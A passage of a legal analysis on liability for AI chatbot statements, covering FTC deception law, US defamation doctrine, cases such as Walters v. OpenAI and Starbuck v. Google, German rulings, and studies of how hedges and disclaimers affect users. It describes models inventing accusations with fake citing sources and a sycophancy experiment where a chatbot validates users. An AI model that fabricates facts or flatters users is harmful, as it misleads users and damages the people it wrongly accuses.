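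"Medically necessary" is easier to treat as a factual claim than "I'd avoid them" or a ranking of presidents. A patient who hears it from a professional body will probably assume that experts have examined the evidence. Under the FTC's 1983 letter, expert opinion generally counts as a representation of fact, so the agency can argue about what the evidence showed. But experts can agree on the results of every study and still disagree about how to weigh uncertain benefits against risks. A court would need to distinguish a false account of the evidence from a medical judgment that the FTC doesn't share.

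If the FTC won on that basis, the decision would be most useful against an assistant that told a patient a treatment was "medically necessary" and implied that it had reviewed the research. It would be less useful against a chatbot's ranking of presidents, which implies no comparable body of evidence. The agency would also have to show that the developer was responsible for the AI's statement, which it doesn't have to do when a professional association publishes its own views.

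In May 2026 a court issued an injunction against the agency's earlier inquiry. The injunction suggests that an AI company facing demands like Missouri's, for every document behind a model's opinion of a president, might be able to ask a court to intervene before any formal charge. It doesn't settle whether a medical judgment is fact or opinion.

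## When is a chatbot's judgment about a person defamatory?

A judgment about a person can be defamatory only if it states or implies a damaging fact that could be proved false. Donald Trump would have little basis to sue over the chatbots that ranked him last of five presidents on antisemitism, because no evidence could settle the correct order. If one of them had supported its ranking with an invented antisemitic speech, he would have had grounds to sue. Almost all American disputes about AI and defamation involve invented facts like this. No American court appears to have ruled on a model's bare judgment, so the relevant law comes from older cases, mostly about newspapers.

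### From *Gertz* to *Milkovich*

The modern doctrine grew out of a passing remark in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). The magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, had called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the Supreme Court that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea". He reasoned that people correct bad opinions by arguing with them, but that false statements of fact have no constitutional value. Many lower courts concluded that the Constitution protected every opinion, so they needed a way to tell opinions from statements of fact.

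The federal appeals court in Washington offered the best-known method in *Ollman v. Evans* (1984). Two newspaper columnists had opposed the appointment of Bertell Ollman, a Marxist professor, to run a university department, and had quoted an unnamed political scientist who said that Ollman had "no status within the profession". Judge Kenneth Starr's opinion considered four factors:

1. whether the words have a precise meaning that most people share;
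2. whether anyone could verify the statement;
3. what the rest of the article suggests about how to read it;
4. what readers expect from that kind of publication.

A divided court ruled for the columnists, partly because readers of an opinion page expect opinions. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on that court, dissented and called the sentence "a classic and coolly crafted libel".

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected a separate constitutional privilege for opinion. A sports columnist had written that everyone at an Ohio high-school wrestling match knew "in his heart" that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about a brawl there. The newspaper defended this as opinion. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because it implies that the speaker knows facts that show Jones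 lied. A jury could also check the accusation against Milkovich by comparing his testimony to the state athletic association with what he later told a court.

Rehnquist thought existing rules already protected opinion enough. On matters of public concern, at least when the defendant is a media organisation, they protect statements that nobody can prove false. They also protect language that no reasonable person would take as stating actual facts, such as parody or an insult in a heated argument. His example of a protected statement was that Mayor Jones shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin.

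Courts still use the *Ollman* factors, but mainly to decide whether a reasonable reader would read the words as stating a provable fact. States may protect opinion more than *Milkovich* requires, as New York's highest court did in 1991 under the state constitution, giving particular weight to context.

### What a disclosed basis protects

Under section 566 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an opinion is defamatory only if it implies undisclosed facts that are themselves defamatory. The Restatement gives the example of someone who writes about a neighbour, "I think he must be an alcoholic." A jury could find that the writer was implying knowledge of heavy drinking.

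In a second version, the writer draws the same conclusion but explains that they have seen the neighbour only twice in six months, both times sitting in his backyard around 5:30 with a drink in his hand. This letter isn't defamatory, because the reader can see how poor the reasoning is and has no reason to suspect that the writer knows anything worse.

An opinion that discloses the facts behind it can therefore be very unfair and still be safe from a defamation claim. Suppose an assistant tells the homeowner, "Two customers wrote that Pellworth arrived late, so I'd call them dishonest." If those two reviews exist, Pellworth probably has no claim, because the homeowner can see that the charge rests only on lateness, which is poor evidence of dishonesty.

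That protection fails if the disclosed facts are false. Under the Restatement, someone who supports an opinion with false and defamatory facts is liable for the facts, though not for the opinion drawn from them. Rehnquist went slightly further in *Milkovich* and wrote that an opinion may itself imply a false assertion if the stated facts are incorrect or incomplete. An assistant that searches the web could easily give incomplete facts. It might find a report that a customer had sued a roofer for fraud but miss a later one that the customer had made the story up.

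An invented source is worse than a missing one because it makes a false accusation more believable without giving the reader the help that normally justifies protecting a disclosed-basis opinion. "According to county court records, Pellworth has been sued four times for fraud" looks like something a homeowner could check, and many won't bother for that reason. Those who do will find no such cases but may assume they searched the wrong records.

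### The answers about Pellworth

The answer about the four lawsuits is still the clearest case for Pellworth, because the advice attached to them doesn't turn them into opinion.

"I'd avoid them" on its own is probably safe from a defamation claim. The homeowner may infer that the assistant knows something against the firm, but it could be high prices, slow replies or a poor website. The neighbour in the Restatement was at least accused of a specific vice, whereas Pellworth would have to disprove a fact that nobody can identify. The homeowner might do better under consumer law, where the implied evidence needn't be defamatory.

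"They are dishonest" is close to Rehnquist's example of calling Jones a liar, but courts often treat broad accusations as insults. In *Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing Association v. Bresler* (1970), the Supreme Court protected newspaper reports that critics at a public meeting had called a real estate developer's negotiating position "blackmail", because no reader would have thought he had committed that crime. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that "scam", as used in an article about a property development, was too imprecise to be defamatory.

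The fourth *Ollman* factor is hard to apply to an assistant because its answers don't belong to a settled kind of publication. Readers can recognize an opinion page, but the same chat window may produce a tax calculation, a limerick and a view on roofers in much the same confident tone. A court would have to rely more on what the user asked. Someone who types "Write a rude poem about Pellworth" should expect exaggeration, while someone who asks "Is Pellworth honest?" is looking for information.

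A refusal to judge Pellworth could be defamatory only if it included a damaging reason. For example, "I can't discuss Pellworth because of the criminal investigation" would imply that the firm is under criminal investigation.

### What people have complained about

Seven American disputes show how rarely a model's judgment has been the main issue.

| Dispute | Allegedly false output | Fact or opinion? | Status |
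|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A radio host embezzled money | Fact | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | An aerospace educator was a convicted criminal | Fact | Sent to arbitration in 2024 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | A state had sued a solar firm | Fact | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | An activist took part in the Capitol riot | Fact | Settled in August 2025 |
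| Senator Blackburn's complaint to Google | A state trooper had accused her of sexual misconduct | Fact | No lawsuit appears to have followed |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | 22 statements, mostly about crimes and abuse | Mostly fact, with one clear mixture | Google lost its motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | An author was serving a life sentence | Fact | Amended complaint filed in October 2026 |

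Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing search engine merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The combined biography was false of both men, even though most of the information in it was true of one or the other. A federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024. Arbitration is private and sets no precedent, so the case is unlikely to clarify the law for other developers.

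Wolf River sued Google over the false report about Minnesota's attorney general that preceded its cancelled contracts. According to the complaint, Google's answer cited many sources, none of which contained the accusation. A customer who glanced at the links would reasonably have thought they supported it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google in October 2025 about Gemma, a family of models that outside developers can download. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma generated an account of a scandal involving a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. Blackburn said that there had been no such accusation and no such person, and that she had first run for the state senate in 1998. The links Gemma supplied as evidence led to error pages or unrelated articles. She called the answer defamation, and Google then withdrew Gemma from its AI Studio website.

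James Keene, whose life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that Google's search summaries described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He alleges in his complaint that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of the defamation suit proceed in September 2026. In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September.

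Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta, for more than $5 million, also concerned a checkable event. Starbuck said he was in Tennessee during the Capitol riot. According to Fortune, a Meta spokesperson responded that the company had already released updates to improve its models. They settled before any court decided whether Meta was liable, and Starbuck later advised the company about AI bias.

One output in Starbuck's later complaint against Google comes closest to a disputed judgment. Adams lists the 22 outputs, which date from August to October 2025. Four say he was involved in the Capitol riot, and nine report accusations that others had supposedly made against him. In the eleventh, Google's AI allegedly stated that Starbuck posed an unacceptable level of risk to children because of his "confirmed criminal record". How much risk is acceptable is a judgment, but the criminal record was fictitious,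 so this is an opinion with a disclosed but false basis. It has the same structure as the answer about Pellworth's four lawsuits.

Starbuck also says that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, would argue for his execution when asked. He did not include this extreme opinion among the 22 statements he is suing over. It would have been much harder to prove false than a claim that he had been convicted of a crime, though he may have left it out for other reasons, such as its age.

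In *Starbuck*, Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory and argued about publication, fault and damages instead, so the ruling doesn't decide how to distinguish fact from opinion. A developer whose model had said only "Starbuck is a bad influence on children" would presumably have argued first that the statement was an opinion.

### *Walters* and the reader who knew better

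In the first of these cases to reach a judgment, ChatGPT had given the false embezzlement accusation to Frederick Riehl, a journalist who had asked it to summarise a lawsuit. Although the accusation was clearly not an opinion, Judge Tracie Cason held that the answer did not communicate "actual facts" to Riehl (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

Cason based the decision on what Riehl knew. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had read its warnings, and knew that its training data predated the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) likewise attributes the result to the warnings and to Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the output.

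OpenAI borrowed this argument from the law of parody. AEI compares it with a Supreme Court case about a magazine's obscene joke advertisement featuring the minister Jerry Falwell, which no reader could have taken as fact. The comparison is strained because a parody isn't meant to be believed, while ChatGPT's summary was supposed to be accurate but wasn't. People who know that a newspaper sometimes makes mistakes still take its reports as factual.

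The ruling is easier to defend if it depends on Riehl's specific grounds for doubt, which the homeowner would not have. It would be much harder to defend as a rule that ChatGPT never states facts, because few people would pay for an assistant if they believed that. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects Cason's assumption about reasonable users to become harder to sustain as people rely more on AI in everyday and professional decisions.

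*Walters* was also an unusually weak case. Walters conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and Cason found for OpenAI on fault as well. Her decision does not bind courts in other states, and the Delaware court in *Starbuck* declined to follow it when Google asked for dismissal. Under Delaware law, a statement can be defamatory even if the recipient doesn't believe it. Adams also noted that Cason ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, whereas Google had yet to prove which warnings its users saw.

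### Two German rulings

German courts have been quicker to treat a chatbot's answer as a statement of fact by its developer. In *Campact v. xAI*, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction on 23 September 2025 over a post in which the chatbot Grok falsely said that Campact, a campaign group, received government money. According to Heise's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must ensure that its AI no longer claims taxpayers finance Campact.

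The post was a claim of fact, since anyone with access to Campact's accounts could check it. The court saw no sign that users would read it differently because a machine had written it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court thought Grok's statements had more authority because Grok had described them as based on facts. An American court could accept this reasoning about how readers understand Grok without accepting that xAI adopted the statement by displaying it on an account it operated.

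xAI also had the burden of proving the statement true, and made no attempt to do so. In an American case about a matter of public concern, Campact would normally have had to prove it false. This makes little difference to an invented lawsuit, which court records can disprove, but it could decide a case about "They pad their invoices". Pellworth would find it expensive to prove that it had never overcharged anyone.

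A Munich case involved something closer to an evaluative statement. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for a publishing house, and people who searched for the two together saw an AI summary that began, "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices." According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, the summary then listed subscription traps, poor customer service and content that paying customers could not access. The court found that the system had confused the publisher with other companies.

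"Dubious" is as vague as "scam" was in the American property case. But "known for" suggests that other people have complained, and the list made the accusation specific. An American court might well have protected "dubious" and allowed a claim over the subscription traps. The equivalent answer to the homeowner would be "Yes, Pellworth are dishonest. They bill for work they haven't done."

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, the judges answered that the summary was "a self-contained statement" and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* dates the ruling to 28 May 2026 and gives the maximum fine as €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. Google said it would appeal.

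Neither German ruling solves the hardest problem for American plaintiffs, which is proving that the company was at fault. They usually ask for money and must prove fault to get it, whereas a German claimant who wants only an injunction does not have to prove fault.

### The problem of fault

Under *Gertz*, a state may not hold a publisher liable for defamation without fault when the subject is of public concern. Almost all states also require at least negligence in private matters, according to Volokh's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning knowing or reckless falsehood.

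These rules assume that someone chose the words. A newspaper has a reporter who wrote the accusation and an editor who approved it, and lawyers can ask both what they knew. A lawyer quoted by The Daily Record (2025) asked about a largely autonomous AI, "Who do you look at for the mental state of what was said?" Looking at the model itself is unlikely to help. Henderson and colleagues deny that AI acts consciously or with purpose, and even a model that knew it was lying would not be the defendant. In a case against a company, the plaintiff has to show what the people responsible for the publication knew.

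Walters tried to rely on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. Cason thought accepting this would make the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. For actual malice, she required evidence that somebody at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this particular output was probably false, a requirement AEI emphasises. She seems right about actual malice, which has always concerned the specific statement. Negligence is different, because a company can be careless about a whole class of statements. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done.

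OpenAI's expert called its efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut that evidence. Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the standard by which courts would judge it. A smaller developer with a similar error rate might fail the same test.

Fault is even harder to prove when the defamatory fact is only implied. In *Newton v. NBC* (1990), the singer Wayne Newton complained that a news broadcast had implied that the Mafia had helped him buy a casino. The Ninth Circuit overturned the jury's verdict for him, holding that it was not enough that the journalists should have foreseen how viewers would understand the report. If a public figure complained that a model's "I wouldn't trust her with money" implied theft, a court following *Newton* would want evidence that someone at the developer meant to imply it or realised that the sentence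 did, and such evidence would almost never exist.

To show actual malice, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory "sensational". Adams used the same word but let the theory proceed, because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage.

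The confession is poor evidence because a chatbot doesn't ordinarily have access to other people's conversations or to its developer's motives, and an exact seven-digit figure is the kind of detail a model might invent. Google observed that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI on this one subject after showing that it routinely said false things about him. Google's records should now show whether any of the confession is true.

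The letters Starbuck sent are more promising. Google's legal department received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 outputs is dated 14 August. Adams did not know what the letters said, but thought they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people able to stop them. If Starbuck can prove that, he can rely on what Google's employees knew and failed to do, without having to show what the model intended.

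### Volokh's proposal: liability after notice

Volokh had proposed a rule of this kind in 2023. He imagines that R.R., whom ChatGPT has linked to a federal crime, tells the company that the prosecution never happened and that the supporting quotations don't appear in the publications cited. An employee can check both points with a few searches. The company then knows the accusation is false, and if it does nothing and the model repeats the accusation, the company is acting knowingly or recklessly.

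Volokh suggests that the company could add a filter that compares each answer with a table of assertions known to be false and blocks any match. He doesn't expect it to retrain the model. The company would need to take reasonable steps, but it would not be liable for knowing defamation if a reworded accusation occasionally got past the filter. Volokh compares the company with a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book it didn't write once someone has told it about the libel.

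The proposal works very well for the four invented lawsuits. Pellworth could send the developer a search of the court records, and the developer could stop its assistant from linking the firm with fraud suits. This would protect Pellworth's reputation with its next customer, but not with the homeowner who has already read the answer. Volokh would allow negligence claims for some of the losses from such earlier answers.

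Pellworth might never find out about the answer, however, because an assistant's accusation, unlike a newspaper's, may appear in thousands of private conversations and in different words each time. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves propose that developers warn users about hallucinations and keep search records for a limited time, so that people could prove who had seen a false statement. They would treat a developer that met both duties as a distributor of information, with "breathing space" for errors it couldn't avoid. Keeping the records would help Pellworth but give the assistant's users less privacy.

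Dishonest roofers can also send notices. Volokh would not make a company investigate a genuine dispute, such as when an assistant accurately repeats a credible source's accusation and the roofer denies it. But blocking every disputed criticism may cost the company less than having someone read the evidence. If 1,000 contractors complained, 900 of them about true statements, a company that blocked everything would avoid all 1,000 possible lawsuits, but homeowners would lose 900 accurate warnings.

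Notice to the developer is also much less useful when the complaint is about a judgment. If Pellworth objects to "I'd avoid them", the developer doesn't learn that the sentence is false, because no search of court records could prove it false. "They are dishonest" is less clear. The developer could reasonably check whether its system had any basis for the implied accusation, and a court could reasonably hold the developer responsible for repeating it after learning that it had no basis.

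In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh also discusses what may be the strongest argument for immunity, that an AI answer is a useful first step in someone's research. The law could protect such answers much as it often protects people who report suspected child abuse in good faith. John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains that Volokh rejects this argument because an official who receives an abuse report knows to investigate it, while many people who ask an assistant about a roofer will simply act on the answer.

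Goldberg expects too little liability rather than too much. Someone who lost a job because an employer read a false accusation would have a strong claim, but most people won't know who saw the accusation or how it harmed them. Wolf River has unusually direct evidence because its former customers explained why they had cancelled. Goldberg also thinks Congress might give AI companies immunity after a few expensive judgments.

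### Bambauer and the negligence approach

Negligence could in principle cover the first false answer as well as the repeated one. Jane Bambauer's 2023 essay on negligent AI speech is the usual starting point, though it concerns physical injury caused by speech, not defamation. In the introduction, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she concentrates on *duty*, or whether the law requires the defendant to take care at all. Without a duty, a negligence claim fails even if the company was careless and someone was hurt.

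Bambauer finds that the answer depends heavily on the analogy a court chooses. If an assistant is like a book, there is usually no duty. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people who had relied on a guide to wild mushrooms needed liver transplants, and the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. According to the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, the court feared discouraging people from sharing ideas. If an assistant is more like a doctor, it may owe its user a good deal of care. Bambauer also considers treating a model as a precocious child whose parents failed to supervise it, which would lead courts to examine how the developer finds and corrects recurring harms.

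The University of Florida's *Negligent AI Speech* proposes treating AI output, by default, like Google search results or mass media when deciding whether there is a duty of care. This presumption would make it hard for a homeowner to sue over a careless answer that caused an injury. It would do less to protect a developer from a claim by Pellworth, because defamation law already makes mass media liable for negligence, such as a newspaper carelessly inventing four lawsuits.

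Bambauer warns that existing duty rules could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on the analogy. This is a serious problem for a company trying to plan ahead, because the same assistant may act like a reference book at one moment and a financial adviser at another, and its developer can't easily predict which comparison a court will prefer.

Nina Brown applies similar thinking to defamation, treating a chatbot as a product that may be defectively designed. Margot Kaminski, also writing in Jotwell, lists Brown's examples of possible defects, including training on data full of falsehoods, prioritizing sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test for hallucinations. Volokh's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* also draws on the comparison with product design.

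A court could then ask whether a safer design was worth its cost. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers about contractors and 300 of them contain invented lawsuits. Checking court records costs one cent per answer, or $10,000, and would prevent 270 of them. The check is worth its cost if the average invented lawsuit does more than about $37 of harm, which a single lost roofing job would easily exceed. On those figures, a developer that knew about the check and left it out would look negligent.

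Real figures would be harder to obtain, and Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models*, accepts that judges and juries might struggle with technical disputes over which designs are feasible. Kaminski also isn't sure that the Supreme Court would let a public figure avoid the First Amendment's actual-malice rule by calling a defamatory chatbot a defective product. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Court required proof of at least recklessness so that fear of liability would not discourage lawful speech. A private firm such as Pellworth would have less to worry about, since *Gertz* already allows it to sue for negligence.

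The cost calculation depends on being able to count the false lawsuits. There is no agreed count of errors for "I'd avoid them," so a court could not tell whether a different design would have reduced those errors. A plaintiff could ask how often the assistant gives such advice when it has no information about a firm, and a developer could measure that. A high rate would show that the advice was unsupported, but Pellworth would still need to identify a false fact that the advice implied.

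## Do hedges and disclaimers change the legal result?

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" may help a company in a defamation case, but it does very little in a deceptive-practices case. A hedge that limits one particular claim in the answer can help under both laws if the hedge is true. The difference in how general warnings are treated is a little surprising, because both laws depend on how a reasonable person would understand the words. It probably exists because the FTC has decades of experience suing companies that put the truth in small print, while courts have only begun to consider how a chatbot's warning affects an accusation in its answer.

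### Fine print and the net impression

In 1999 and 2000, a group of internet companies mailed about 4.4 million offers, each with a check, usually for $3.50, attached to something that looked like an invoice. Small print on the back explained that cashing the check meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed the check and then found charges of $19.95 or $29.95 a month on their phone bills. Fewer than 1% of them ever logged on.

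In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a mailing containing a check was deceptive, even though its fine print was accurate, because it gave the net impression that the check was a refund. One of the companies involved had paid for a survey in which 87.9% of 256 people who read the back of the offer understood it. The court gave the survey little weight because it showed that people can understand fine print once someone points it out, but not that they would have noticed it.

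A developer that relied on its terms of use would have the same problem. Even if a homeowner could explain the clause on accuracy after looking it up, that wouldn't show that the clause had affected how they read "sued four times for fraud".

A prominent disclaimer can also fail. Removatron sold a $4,000 machine that supposedly removed hair permanently by sending radio waves down a pair of tweezers. The company told buyers that the machine wouldn't work for everyone and that permanent results took several treatments. In *Removatron International Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1989), the First Circuit agreed with the FTC that these qualifications did not dispel the overall message. A disclaimer has to be prominent and clear enough to change what the claim appears to mean and "to leave an accurate impression". The warning that the machine wouldn't work for everyone only stated what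 people already assume about any product.

The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" is open to the same criticism, because it gives the homeowner no more reason to doubt the four lawsuits than to doubt Pellworth's phone number. A developer could reply that some users need the warning because people know less about the failings of AI than about those of beauty products, though that argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now.

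Calling a factual claim an opinion doesn't help either. The First Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Direct Marketing Concepts, Inc.* (2010) concerned infomercials that promoted coral calcium and Supreme Greens as cures for cancer and other diseases. The sellers argued that disclaimers had presented the shows as the speakers' opinions and had denied that the products were meant to cure anything. They had little evidence that the disclaimers aired. Even if the disclaimers had aired, the court reasoned, a claim that studies prove a cure, followed by a disclaimer that this is opinion and there is no cure, leaves "an overall impression of nonsense, not clarity". The court upheld an order for the main defendants to give up about $48 million. The sentence "Pellworth have been sued four times for fraud, but that's only my opinion" has the same defect, because it makes a factual claim and then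 calls it an opinion.

The timing of a disclaimer also matters. In an unpublished decision, the Fifth Circuit (2013) saw "considerable purchase" in the argument that a judge should not let disclosures made at the contract stage offset what companies had said in their radio ads and on their websites. On that view, if a developer advertises that its assistant checks court records, a disclaimer at sign-up would come too late because the false claim has already attracted the customer.

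The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that the FTC now applies the net-impression test to a customer's whole path to a purchase as well as to single advertisements. The agency did this in a complaint about subscription offers, where the broader view counted against the sellers. According to a note on the legal site Mondaq, a disclosure may fail if it is small, low-contrast or at odds with a more prominent message. A disclaimer in faint grey text under a chat box is clearly at risk. In principle, though, looking at the whole path could also help a company that followed a vague advertisement with a clear warning.

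### The same warning in a defamation case

Warnings matter more in defamation law, where they are part of the context for judging whether a reasonable reader would take an answer as fact. They counted in OpenAI's favour in *Walters*, but the reader there had other reasons to doubt the answer, so the case doesn't show what effect a warning has by itself.

A warning may also bear on fault. A developer that warns users about errors has taken at least one precaution, and a court deciding whether it was negligent could give it some credit for that. The credit shouldn't be large if an easy search of court records would have prevented the accusation. A warning doesn't have this benefit under Section 5, where fault doesn't matter.

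The two laws treat the words "in my opinion" the same way. Under *Milkovich*, those words do not protect an implied falsehood, and the First Circuit reached a similar conclusion about the infomercials.

Pellworth is also in a worse position than the homeowner, who sees the warning and can check the accusation. Pellworth never accepted the terms of use and depends on strangers to take them seriously. Even a reader who mostly disbelieves the accusation may still harm the firm. Most homeowners with similar quotes from Pellworth and a rival would hire the rival, even if they thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the fraud suits were real.

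### Four kinds of warning

No court has compared the main hedges and disclaimers, so the ratings here are predictions based on the cases. They apply to an assistant answering a question about whether to hire Pellworth.

| Device | Example | Deception law | Defamation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in the terms of use | "Output may be inaccurate and you should not rely on it." | Very weak, since few people will connect it with a particular answer | Weak, unless this reader knew about it |
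| Standing notice on the screen | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Weak, because it applies equally to everything | Some help with how people read the answer and with showing care |
| Stock sentence in the answer | "I'm an AI, so please verify this." | Slightly better, because it is harder to miss | Some help, but almost none if it only labels a factual charge as opinion |
| Specific hedge | "I found two complaints about lateness. I haven't searched court records." | Strong if true, because it changes what the answer claims | Strong if true, because the reader can see the basis |

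The specific hedge works well because it narrows the claim. A homeowner who reads it learns that two people complained about lateness and that nobody has checked for lawsuits, and both points are accurate. The hedge also discloses how little inquiry supports the answer, as *Omnicare* encourages.

A hedge is much less useful when the accusation stays in. "They may have been sued four times for fraud, though I haven't checked court records" makes clear that there was no search, but the homeowner will wonder where the number four came from. A reasonable person could take the sentence to mean that some report of four lawsuits exists. If there is no such report, the sentence still implies a false fact despite the hedge.

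A hedge can also contain a false statement. "I searched the court records, but the results were unclear" is untrue if the assistant searched nothing, and the claim would probably make the answer more convincing.

### How people respond to hedges

Researchers have tested whether a warning makes readers discount what follows. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers based these answers on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot and selected them so that half were wrong. For two of the groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and general for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). Everyone was free to look things up.

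The table gives the estimated share of people who got a question wrong when the search engine had got it wrong.

| Group | No hedge on that answer | Hedge on that answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35% | n/a |
| AI without any hedges | 67% | n/a |
| AI with first-person hedges | 56% | 48% |
| AI with general hedges | 67% | 52% |

Hedges reduced the harm, but people who saw a hedged wrong answer still did clearly worse than people who had no AI. The first-person group also seems to have become warier of answers without hedges. These figures come from an exploratory analysis. In the main analysis, planned in advance, first-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, about the same as having no AI. General hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A real assistant would be wrong far less than half the time, so making people doubt it would help less.

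How confidently an answer is worded greatly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many phrases on trivia questions, where people could accept the model's answer or look it up themselves. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be due to chance.

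A similar hedge worked much better on trivia than on medical questions, partly because some people in the medical experiment would have been wrong anyway. What came after the hedge may also have mattered. Kim and colleagues' hedges introduced a full answer with linked sources, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer.

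Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. A model assigns a probability to its chosen answer, which the user normally doesn't see. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, that probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from their wording.

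The researchers then had the models write responses of three lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were considerably better at judging whether the answers were right. This was a simulation using responses already collected, and selecting those cases didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions.

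These experiments fit the net-impression rule fairly well. A few words of doubt have a large effect when they make up most of the message, but probably a smaller one when three confident paragraphs follow.

### How people respond to general warnings

The evidence for standing notices is much weaker. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner, which read "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

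A more explicit banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". People who saw it trusted the chatbot a little less and thought it less objective, but they remained about as convinced that they had been in the right and about as unwilling to repair the relationship. The data can't rule out a small effect on how right people felt. Still, the experiment separates what people think of an assistant from what its advice does to them, which a court could easily confuse. A developer could produce an honest survey showing that its notice lowers trust, even though the notice might leave the advice just as influential. The survey in *Cyberspace.com* had a similar weakness, since it measured understanding when the issue was whether anyone would notice.

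Flattery about a quarrel is very different from a false claim about a roofer, and people may find it easier to discount a claim about somebody else. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments closer to Pellworth's case and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they describe, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

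*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) offers some evidence on the other side. When people were estimating numbers, a disclaimer about relying on the model led fewer of them to adopt its advice almost entirely. The paper also tested law-school admission questions and warned that results from one task may not carry over to another.

A notice telling people to check an answer works only if they do so. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants reported using the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the answers but clicked a link for only about a third. One explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer." *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But sources help only if they bear on the answer,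 and Wolf River alleges that Google's sources did not support the accusation.

The experiments only partly support the law's assumption. People do discount an answer when its wording casts doubt on it, though often by less than they should. There is little reason to presume that they discount an answer because of a notice that never changes. A judge who treats such a notice as proof that nobody took the accusation seriously is assuming a fact that the company should have to support with evidence about its own users.

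### When a hedge misleads

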